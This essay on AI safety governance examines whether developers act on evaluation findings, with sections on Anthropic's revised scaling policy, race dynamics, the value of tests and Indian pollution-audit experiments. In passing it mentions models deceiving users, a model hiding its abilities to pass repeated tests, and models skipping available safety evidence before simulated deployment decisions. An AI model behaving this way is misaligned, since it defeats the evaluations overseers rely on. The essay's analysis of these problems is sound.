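The wording of a safety framework matters most when a company has to apply it to its own product. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog, cites xAI, which had set a limit on how often a model may lie in a particular test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit, saying the limit didn't apply to coding models. OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" when critics said one of its releases had breached it. Either company's reading may have been correct, but no independent body had the power to settle the question before the release.

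### Whether companies keep their promises

A strict framework is worth little if the company ignores it, and a company with a vague one may be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues can't distinguish these cases, because they scored only the documents. They note that xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports them. They also gave credit for having a process without judging whether it was any good, so a threshold set far too high could still score well. (Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

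In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined what 16 companies had done to meet eight commitments on matters such as testing models and protecting their weights from theft. Most of the companies signed in 2023. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

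On average, the companies satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which helps sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep the promises that make them money. But a score of zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company has to publish its models' abilities to advertise them, but it may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements and dealings with officials private. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because half of them passed automatically because they didn't make models that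 produce either.

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a promise had changed a company's behavior, since the company may have promised what it was going to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently because of it. A developer might likewise have made a change without a safety finding, which makes it hard to tell whether it acted on the finding.

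The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, relies more on expert judgment. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

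The index includes conduct that a study of frameworks would miss, such as how companies respond to incidents and treat whistleblowers. But its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so it isn't a fully independent check on Stelling and colleagues' work. The index's indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A company could reasonably decline both and still respond well to its test results.

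These studies show that developers could disregard a finding without breaking a clear promise, and that promises alone don't secure full compliance, at least judging by public information. None of the studies observed a developer deciding what to do about a bad result. To find out whether developers do disregard findings, we have to look at what happens when keeping a promise becomes expensive.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

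Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

The company hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other developers would copy the idea. It expected that a single company could not achieve some of the later safeguards alone, but hoped that governments would be helping by then.

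Anthropic writes that it developed better classifiers against chemical and biological misuse to comply with its own rules. It activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, but if it is accurate, a rule that the company wrote and could have changed still affected what its engineers built. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first such policy.

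The pledge always allowed an exception. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause from version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, that applied if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that going ahead would then add little to the existing risk, and said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

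Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The gap between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry is clearest at the threshold for automated research. Anthropic provisionally defines this threshold as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Its own plan for this threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, develop better attacks on its own safeguards, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports. The plan does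 not include a promise to stop if the company can't make the argument it recommends.

Under the policy, Anthropic also aims to follow the industry recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its public Frontier Safety Roadmap sets other goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding. Anthropic will grade its own progress on them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to reach it.

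Anthropic's reasons for changing its safety policy were ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of acting alone while rivals continued. It could have kept the old structure by defining the highest safety levels so loosely that it would easily comply. Anthropic decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose, and instead changed the rules before its models reached those levels.

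Critics object more to what Anthropic changed than to how it explained the changes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the pledge, and writes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided promises to pause. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining itself at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they changed their frameworks.

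Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the change, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result, but the incentive he describes can affect a finding before it reaches the person who decides. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would force a ruinous delay, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to conclude that it hasn't.

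Stricter rules are not a simple answer, because a severe penalty for a bad result gives the company a stronger motive to avoid finding one, at least while its own staff interpret the results. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy may therefore make the company more candid, since it can admit that a model is dangerous without triggering an automatic pause, but the admission also has fewer consequences. If someone who doesn't lose money from a delay judged the results, a policy could keep the consequences without discouraging candour, but Anthropic's policy leaves the main decisions inside the company.

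### Safety relative to rivals

According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Other companies have written similar reasoning into their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to less careful rivals. Google DeepMind's third framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds beyond the risk competitors have already created. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

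The reason for these provisions is sensible. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company that withholds its model protects few people and loses customers to a less careful rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage companies whose competitors take fewer precautions.

But judging a model only by how much it adds to existing risk can lower standards across a whole industry. Suppose a developer releases a model with weak protection against biological misuse. A second developer relaxes its safeguards to slightly above that level because doing so would add little to the existing risk. A third compares itself with both and does the same. Each can truthfully claim that its contribution is small, though together they have made misuse much easier than if all three had kept to a fixed limit.

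OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this because it must announce any such change, which lets outsiders object. But OpenAI itself judges whether the overall risk has risen, and staying more protective than the least careful developer may not require strong safeguards.

It is harder to establish how much rivals gain when one developer waits, and Anthropic changed its policy before the situation it feared had arisen. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other leading companies stopping too. Companies that wanted to be careful but feared falling behind would say this, but so could a company with no intention of stopping, since it can be fairly sure that nobody will meet the condition.

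Competition can also weaken the evidence. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days for some testers. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Both may be true, since automated tests are faster, but experts who try to draw out a model's hidden abilities still need time. If a launch date leaves them too little, their findings will be inconclusive because of the schedule, but someone who read only those findings would conclude that the company needed better evaluation science.

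### How much the cost of acting matters

The governance view predicts that a developer's response to a safety finding will depend on how burdensome it is to act, even when the evidence stays much the same, whereas the information view predicts that it will depend mainly on how clear the evidence is. Anthropic's decisions allow a rough comparison. The company accepted the burden of ASL-3 safeguards despite uncertain evidence, but changed its policy for higher levels, where the evidence was also ambiguous and the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

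This favours the governance view, because similar uncertainty led to different responses when the burden of acting differed. But the evidence comes from only one company, and the two cases differ in other ways. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 in response to a particular model, but rewrote the policy for models it had not yet built. It also cited ambiguity as one reason for the rewrite. Clearer evidence might have persuaded governments to act, which would have reduced the burden of acting alone.

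Companies sometimes take expensive precautions that no law requires. OpenAI acted on inconclusive evidence when it paused some work on Astra, and it later held back GPT‑6.1 Astra. It therefore goes too far to claim that developers discount safety findings no matter how good the evidence is.

Defenders of the governance view can reply that these companies had incentives too. A cautious decision may protect a company's reputation, keep worried employees from leaving, or make strict regulation less likely. That is plausible, but it makes the argument difficult to test. If launching and waiting can both be explained by incentives, no decision could count against the theory. The theory is useful only if its defenders can identify in advance which pressures will be strongest.

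A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. It holds that the more a developer would lose by responding to a safety finding, the stronger the evidence must be before it acts. Better evaluation can still change a decision by turning a weak warning into a strong one, and a rule that binds every competitor can change the same decision by reducing what the developer loses by waiting. Which matters more depends on how far the evidence and the potential loss are from the point where the developer would change its mind.

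### Whether evaluations without rules do harm

Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that an evaluation nobody acts on can be worse than a wasted opportunity. He considers evaluations a cornerstone of safety policy and wrote the essay because he worried about their political future, at a time when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model.

Leicht's first concern is publicity. A report that a model can deceive people or carry out cyberattacks is also evidence to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Developers control who gets access to a model before release and which results appear in its system card, so they can promote findings that are alarming enough to impress people but not to stop a launch. Evaluators also have reasons to go along with this, since a frightening result attracts far more attention than a careful estimate of how often a model misbehaves. He doesn't measure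 how much this publicity helps sales, and a model that deceives people presumably puts off some business customers.

Leicht also thinks that alarming results become less persuasive when they lead to no action. He argues that they either show a model is so dangerous that evaluators should demand the company stop, or show only where the technology is heading, which makes the alarm about the current model overblown. He believed the second was true at the time. If evaluators keep publishing dramatic findings and companies keep releasing models without disaster, opponents of regulation will be able to say that the earlier warnings were wrong.

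That is a reasonable fear, though he gives no evidence that officials or the public have become less responsive. Some later events count against it. The Future of Life Institute writes that in the first half of 2026 models crossed thresholds past which companies considered them too consequential to release without robust restrictions. People who had become used to ignoring evaluations would not have imposed those restrictions.

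Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence make the stronger claim that evaluation as currently practised does more harm than good. They argue that finding a dangerous capability is useful only if someone can stop the company from releasing the model, which outside evaluators can't do. They also argue that by searching for proof of danger, evaluators accept that a company may continue until somebody finds it. The campaigners think companies should instead have to prove their models safe, because leading experts have warned that the technology could cause human extinction. They add that evaluators can't speak freely because they rely on developers for access, and that evaluation attracts money and talented people that might otherwise have gone to campaigns for binding rules.

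People who support evaluation have answered most of these points. A law that restricts dangerous models needs someone who can identify them, and legislators will find it easier to make existing tests compulsory than to invent a new system. Test results can also help persuade legislators to adopt a rule in the first place. The European Union, California and New York have already passed laws on AI, and some supporters credit evaluators with helping to bring them about.

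These replies are good, but they don't fully answer the complaint about power. Gallagher observes that the Californian, New York and European rules build on the companies' own frameworks, which made the rules easier to pass but left the companies to decide most of what they contain and to check their own compliance. Anthropic satisfies California's act through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy and without binding safeguards. The voluntary work helped produce law, as its supporters say, but the law so far requires little that the companies had not chosen for themselves.

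The claim about wasted effort is the hardest to assess. It would be true if the funders and researchers who support evaluation would otherwise have worked for regulation, and if that work would have succeeded, but neither is obvious. An engineer who is good at testing models may be a poor lobbyist, and a donor who likes evaluation because it seems scientific and uncontroversial might not pay for a political campaign. But some of the people who now work on evaluation probably would have done advocacy, and nobody has tried to count them.

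The worry about independence is easier to act on. Some evaluators' staff used to work at the companies they test. This is common in fields where few people have the expertise, and it doesn't prove that a particular report was too kind. Depending on a developer for access is more serious because the developer can withdraw that access. An evaluator with a legal right to test the model would have less to fear from publishing bad news.

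Leicht suggests a remedy that would not require a new law. Evaluations should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from not releasing the model to releasing it without limits, and should specify whether a result concerns the current model or the direction of the technology. The recommendation could come from the evaluators or from another body that combines their results. Outsiders could then count how often a developer released a model against advice and check whether the advice was right.

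## When a finding changes a release decision

The calculation below shows how the strength of a finding combines with what a developer would lose by acting on it. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real developer, so only the pattern matters.

### The cut-off

Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release an AI model that has probability *p* of being dangerous. Let *L* be the developer's own loss if it releases a dangerous model, including lawsuits, lost customers, and whatever its leaders would give up to avoid being responsible for the harm. Let *C* be the cost of delaying the release, including lost sales and ground lost to rivals.

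We assume for now that a delay removes the harm completely, perhaps because the developer uses the time to fix the model. Releasing then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while delaying has a loss of *C* whether or not the model was dangerous. A developer that wants to minimise its expected loss delays when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the developer's cut-off. If the developer loses 10 by delaying and 20 by releasing a dangerous model, it will delay only when it thinks the model is more likely than not to be dangerous. If it loses 200 by releasing a dangerous model, a 5% chance that the model is dangerous is enough for it to delay.

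Doctors face the same choice when they can't confirm a diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis at which a doctor should start treatment. For cases that the standard microscope test misses, the calculated threshold is about 2–3%, but most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20–50%. This may be because doctors mind the harm they cause by treating more than the harm they allow by not treating. A developer's actual threshold may also be far from the one an outsider would calculate from money alone.

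### What a test is worth

Say the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 harmless.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. A weak test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would flag 80 dangerous models and 180 harmless ones, so a flagged model would have a 31% chance of being dangerous. A strong test that flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones would flag 95 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones, raising that chance to 68%.

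The value of information is how much the developer's expected loss falls if it sees the test result before deciding. Without a test, the developer chooses whichever option has the lower expected loss, releasing (*p* × *L*) or delaying (*C*). With a test, it chooses the option with the lower expected loss given the result, and its overall expected loss is the average over the possible results.

If *C* = 10 and *L* = 20, the cut-off is 50%. Without a test, the developer releases the model at an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. A positive result on the weak test raises the probability from 10% to only 31%, so the developer still releases the model and the test has no value.

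The developer delays release when the strong test is positive, which happens 14% of the time and adds 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 to its expected loss. In another 0.5% of cases, the test misses a dangerous model and the developer releases it, which adds 0.005 × 20 = 0.1. The developer's expected loss falls from 2 to 1.5, so the strong test is worth 0.5.

At *L* = 60 the cut-off is 17%, and a positive result on either test leads to a delay. The expected loss is 6 without a test, 0.26 × 10 + 0.02 × 60 = 3.8 with the weak test, and 0.14 × 10 + 0.005 × 60 = 1.7 with the strong one. The weak test therefore reduces the expected loss by 2.2 and the strong test by 4.3.

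| *L* | *C* | Cut-off | Decision without a test | Value of weak test | Value of strong test | Value of perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 125% | Release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | Release | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 17% | Release | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | Delay | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | Release | 0.82 | 1.48 | 1.7 |

In the first row, the developer would lose more by delaying than by releasing a dangerous model, so it would release the model even if it were certain of the danger. In the last row, rivals have agreed to wait too, so the developer loses only 3 by delaying instead of 10. This raises the value of the weak test from 0 to 0.82, although the quality of its evidence is unchanged.

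### Why better tests can have no effect

The weak test triples the developer's estimate of the danger, but at *L* = 20 and *C* = 10 it doesn't change the release decision. Economists have studied this effect since the 1980s. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2000) discusses an influential result by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has no marginal value. If more information is eventually useful, its value must then grow at an increasing rate over some range. So if slightly better evaluations don't change developers' behaviour, that doesn't refute the information view, because the next improvement may take the evidence past the cut-off.

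The result depends on how one measures information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that even a little information is valuable if the decision-maker gets the most useful kind. For example, at *L* = 20, a test that detects only 10% of dangerous models but never gives a false alarm is worth 0.1, because it flags 1% of all models and each delay saves the developer 20 − 10 = 10. The weak test detects eight times as many dangerous models but is worth nothing, because its false alarms make every warning too doubtful to justify a delay. A developer that releases by default may respond more to a narrow test with an indisputable result than to a broad one.

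### When data and governance strengthen each other

If a developer has only the weak test and would lose 8 by releasing a dangerous model, giving it the strong test does not change its release decision. Neither does raising its loss to 20, perhaps through a fine, if it keeps the weak test. With both changes, the developer delays release whenever the strong test comes back positive, so data and governance are complements here.

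A developer that already stands to lose 20, by contrast, would act on a warning from the strong test. It would also act on a warning from the weak test if the cost of delay fell to 3 or its loss rose to 60. Either better evidence or better governance alone would therefore have changed its decision.

With *C* fixed at 10, the strong test affects decisions when *L* is between about 15 and 1,720, and the weak one between about 33 and 370. Both tests are most valuable at *L* = 100, where a developer without a test would be indifferent between releasing and delaying. Below that point, the developer releases by default, and a higher *L* makes a warning more valuable. Above it, the developer delays by default, and a test helps only by giving it enough confidence to release. As *L* rises further, a reassuring result must be more reliable to justify release, so each test loses value, and tests and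 strict governance act as substitutes.

The value of improving a test differs from the value of having one. The gain from replacing the weak test with the strong one is 2.1 at *L* = 60 and 4.2 at *L* = 200, and it keeps growing until *L* = 370. It grows because the weak test misses four times as many dangerous models as the strong one, and each miss causes a greater loss as *L* rises. Better data can therefore remain a complement to stricter governance even after the default has changed to delay.

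The governance view is right about a developer whose *L* is below 10, since no test could change its decision. The information view is right about a developer whose *L* is 20 and who has only a weak test, though governance could also change that developer's decision. It is also right about a developer whose *L* is 2,000 and who would release its model if somebody could show that it was safe. Much of the dispute is about which of these positions real developers are in, which we can't determine by arithmetic.

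### When a developer has to show that its model is safe

At *L* = 2,000, the initial 10% chance of danger is twenty times the cut-off, so the developer waits unless someone shows that the model is safe enough. A very strict rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A law that forbids release without approval does so more directly.

This also changes which errors matter most. False alarms make a warning less reliable, but a pass is unreliable mainly because the test misses some dangerous models. After a pass on the weak test, the model still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and eliminating every false alarm would reduce this only to 2.2%. After a pass on the strong test, the chance is 0.58%, just above the 0.5% cut-off. If the strong test detected 96% of dangerous models instead of 95%, the chance after a pass would fall below the cut-off and the developer would release.

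Two independent passes on the strong test would reduce the chance to about 0.03%. But the two results might not be independent, because a model that passed the first time by hiding its abilities would probably pass the second time the same way.

At one extreme of the table, *L* = 8, even a perfect test is worthless. At the other, *L* = 2,000, both imperfect tests are worthless, but a perfect one is worth 9 because it would let the developer release the 90% of models that are harmless. A strict rule can therefore give developers a strong reason to pay for better evaluation.

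If developers had to prove a system safe before releasing it, it is unclear whether they could get the evidence they need. Ziosi and colleagues describe a growing focus on showing that a system is safe enough to deploy, for instance through safety cases, but note that safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. If nobody can produce convincing evidence of safety, the requirement becomes a ban that also keeps harmless models from the public.

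### When a delay removes only part of the harm

If a delay removes only a fraction *r* of the harm, the developer should delay when *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, and its cut-off rises to *C*/(*rL*). At *L* = 60 and *C* = 10, a delay that removes half the harm has a cut-off of 33% instead of 17%, so the weak test's 31% is no longer enough to justify delaying.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which examines whether developers should publish their models' weights, argues that the security value of a restriction depends on how long it delays each kind of user and how useful the withheld ability is to them. A capability evaluation can therefore show that a model is dangerous without showing that holding it back would help. The paper recommends that developers estimate how likely each group of potential users is to get the capability with and without a release.

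Developers can also choose a limited release instead of a full release or a delay. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model a developer that gives a new AI model to people who defend computer systems before releasing it to everyone else. If both sides get the AI model at once, attackers keep an advantage, because they need only one working exploit while defenders have to write, test and distribute a fix. In these calculations, a head start for defenders gave the best results for both them and the developer. A panel of language models estimated what each side could do, so the exact results are uncertain. In practice, Mozilla used early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the public release.

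Weak evidence can be useful when a partial response is available. Suppose restricting access costs the developer 3 and removes 60% of the harm. At *L* = 20, the cut-off for restricting access is 3/(0.6 × 20) = 25%, so a positive result on the weak test justifies restricting access but not a full delay.

### Harm that falls on other people

*L* is the developer's own loss, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model causes a total loss of 2,000, of which the developer bears 20, and that a delay still costs 10. Without a test, the developer releases the model, and the expected total loss is 200. With the strong test, delays cost 1.4 on average and missed dangers add an expected loss of 10, so the total falls to 11.4. The test reduces the expected total loss by 188.6 but the developer's share by only 0.5, so the developer wouldn't run it if it cost 1. This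 is a reason for somebody else to pay for evaluations or require them, even if the developer would respond sensibly to the results.

Making the developer bear the whole 2,000 would lead it to delay every time, at a cost of 10. In this example, the strong test alone therefore does almost as much good as full responsibility for the harm alone. But if the developer has only the weak test, or would lose 8 instead of 20, information alone achieves nothing, while full responsibility still works.

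### Tests a developer would rather not run

So far a free test could never make the developer worse off, because the developer could always ignore the result. A free test can make it worse off when other people can act on the result too. Suppose a law requires a delay after any positive test but lets the developer choose which tests to run. At *L* = 20 and *C* = 10, the developer would do better not to run the weak test, which would raise its expected loss from 2 to 3. If it ran the test, it would have to delay 26% of the time on evidence it considers too weak.

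Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar problem in a model of companies that sell risky products. Companies that must disclose whatever they learn have less reason to investigate, because they can't keep bad results quiet. Companies that may stay silent learn more but hide unfavourable results. Either rule can be better for the public. In the model, customers avoid a product when they learn that it may hurt them, but the victims of an AI catastrophe might never have been customers. The incentive not to investigate therefore applies to AI developers more directly than the effect of disclosure on sales.

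In a loosely related experiment, *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four AI models made simulated deployment decisions and could look at safety evidence first. They skipped it mainly when it was troublesome to retrieve or put the payoff from deploying at risk, rather than because knowing about a problem would oblige them to fix it. Managers may behave differently, so this is only weak evidence that people may avoid looking for reasons other than a duty to act on bad results.

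One solution is to require the tests as well as the response. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control what companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. They point to an American rule that made bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Another solution is better tests. With the strong test, the law in the example would not leave the developer worse off, because the developer would have delayed after a positive result anyway.

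### How information affects a race

The calculation also treats *C* as fixed, but *C* depends on what rivals do, and they may respond to what they learn. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how more information can then make everyone less safe.

In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each rival, where *e* measures how hostile the teams are to each other. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as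 a disaster.

When two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2 and neither knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero. Cutting safety a little would improve a team's chance of winning, but not by enough to justify the added risk if it won.

If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 33% chance of disaster. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, but the damage is limited because a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 42% because the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, even when both are strong. But when teams are less hostile and capability matters little, public information can be safer than private information.

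These results depend on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace this assumption with a probability in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. If two countries have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1 and 88% at *m* = 10.

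Public information is more dangerous than private information only when races are highly decisive. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens above about *m* = 6, where *m* measures decisiveness. Below that, cutting safety gives too little advantage to tempt a leader with a close rival, and public information shows countries that are far behind that they have little reason to race. Knowing nothing about capabilities is still at least as safe as each country knowing only its own.

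Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented some of that rush. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its satellite when the Americans were close behind, and the Americans sped up. These examples fit the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

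Both models concern information about who is likely to win. Everyone in them already knows how dangerous it is to cut safety, so the models can't show what happens when a safety evaluation reveals that the technology is more dangerous than people thought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a model in which two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The countries race if they think losing control would be only moderately bad, but both pause out of self-interest if they think it would be terrible enough.

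In the range between, each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat. Alarming evidence could move rivals into this range, where an agreement that both can trust would be enough for them to pause. It could also persuade only the leader to pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence for now. Its results concern countries rather than companies.

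Publishing a safety finding can slow a race between AI developers or speed it up, depending on what rivals learn from it. Rivals who read that a new model can break into corporate networks learn that the technology is dangerous, but also how close they are to the leader. If they read instead that a common type of safeguard fails, they get a similar warning but learn much less about who is ahead.

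## What experiments and accidents in other industries show

Nobody has given some AI developers better evidence and others stricter rules, then compared what they did. Economists have run similar experiments with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Other researchers have studied what restaurants and surgeons did when officials published their results. In 1986, managers launched the space shuttle Challenger despite a warning from their engineers, and the shuttle was lost.

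### Paying auditors to tell the truth

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant three times, measures what it releases into the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client. Under this system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

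Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, one of which kept the old arrangement. In the other, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings ("backchecks"). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks.

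Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked some of the plants still under the old arrangement. For fine dust from boilers, auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did.

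The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. It did so even when the same audit firm worked for plants in both groups, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit, average emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

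The way the board punishes plants seems to explain this. When an inspection found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit. A moderately dirty plant therefore had little to fear from an honest report, and the dirtiest plants did almost all of the cleanup.

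The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They also introduced the changes together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve without the backchecks or the higher pay.

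Supporters of the information view can point out that plants polluted less once the board could expect accurate reports, even though the legal limits and penalties stayed the same. But the reports became accurate only because a governance reform changed who hired, paid and checked the auditors, and better information reduced pollution only where plants faced a penalty. Gujarat's board later adopted part of the reform. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an article by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, new guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be assigned at random.

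### Why doubling inspections did little

The same researchers ran a second experiment with the board at the same time. They roughly doubled how often the board's own inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants, instead of improving the auditors' reports. If plants pollute because they expect not to be caught, this should have cut pollution a lot.

It lowered total pollution only slightly. Plants that would have been just above the limit moved to just below it, and few others changed. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, a summary by the researchers, rules out the most obvious explanations for the small effect. Most plants had already installed the equipment the board required, it worked when they switched it on, and the penalties could be severe.

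The extra visits found many more plants somewhat above the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. The board already knew where many of the worst polluters were and visited them often. Since it seldom punished anyone else severely, an average plant could expect no penalty even if an inspector came every day. The researchers compare this to a police force that impounds the cars of one in a hundred speeding drivers, the ones doing 100 miles an hour. More speed cameras would catch more people doing 70, who would keep speeding.

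In the decision model's terms, the extra visits raised the chance of detection for plants that would lose almost nothing if caught. Something similar may have happened in nearby Maharashtra. Sudarshan (2023) reports that over half of some 13,200 official tests there between 2012 and 2018 found pollution above legal limits. Officials therefore had plenty of evidence of violations, although the share of all plants breaking the law could have been lower, since inspectors may have concentrated on suspect plants.

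How a regulator chooses which plants to inspect can matter more than how many inspections it makes. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) used the experiment to model how plants and inspectors behave. Left to itself, the board visited half the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. In the model's simulations, inspections the board chose led to three times as much cleanup as the same number of random ones, because officials could use what they knew about the plants.

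The two experiments are hard to reconcile completely. If the board already knew which plants polluted most, honest audits should have added little, yet those were the plants that cut their emissions. The board may have known which plants were the worst but not how much they polluted. Its inspections were short spot checks, and the 2018 paper still describes the board's information as poor. Emissions may also have fallen less after the audits than the main estimate suggests.

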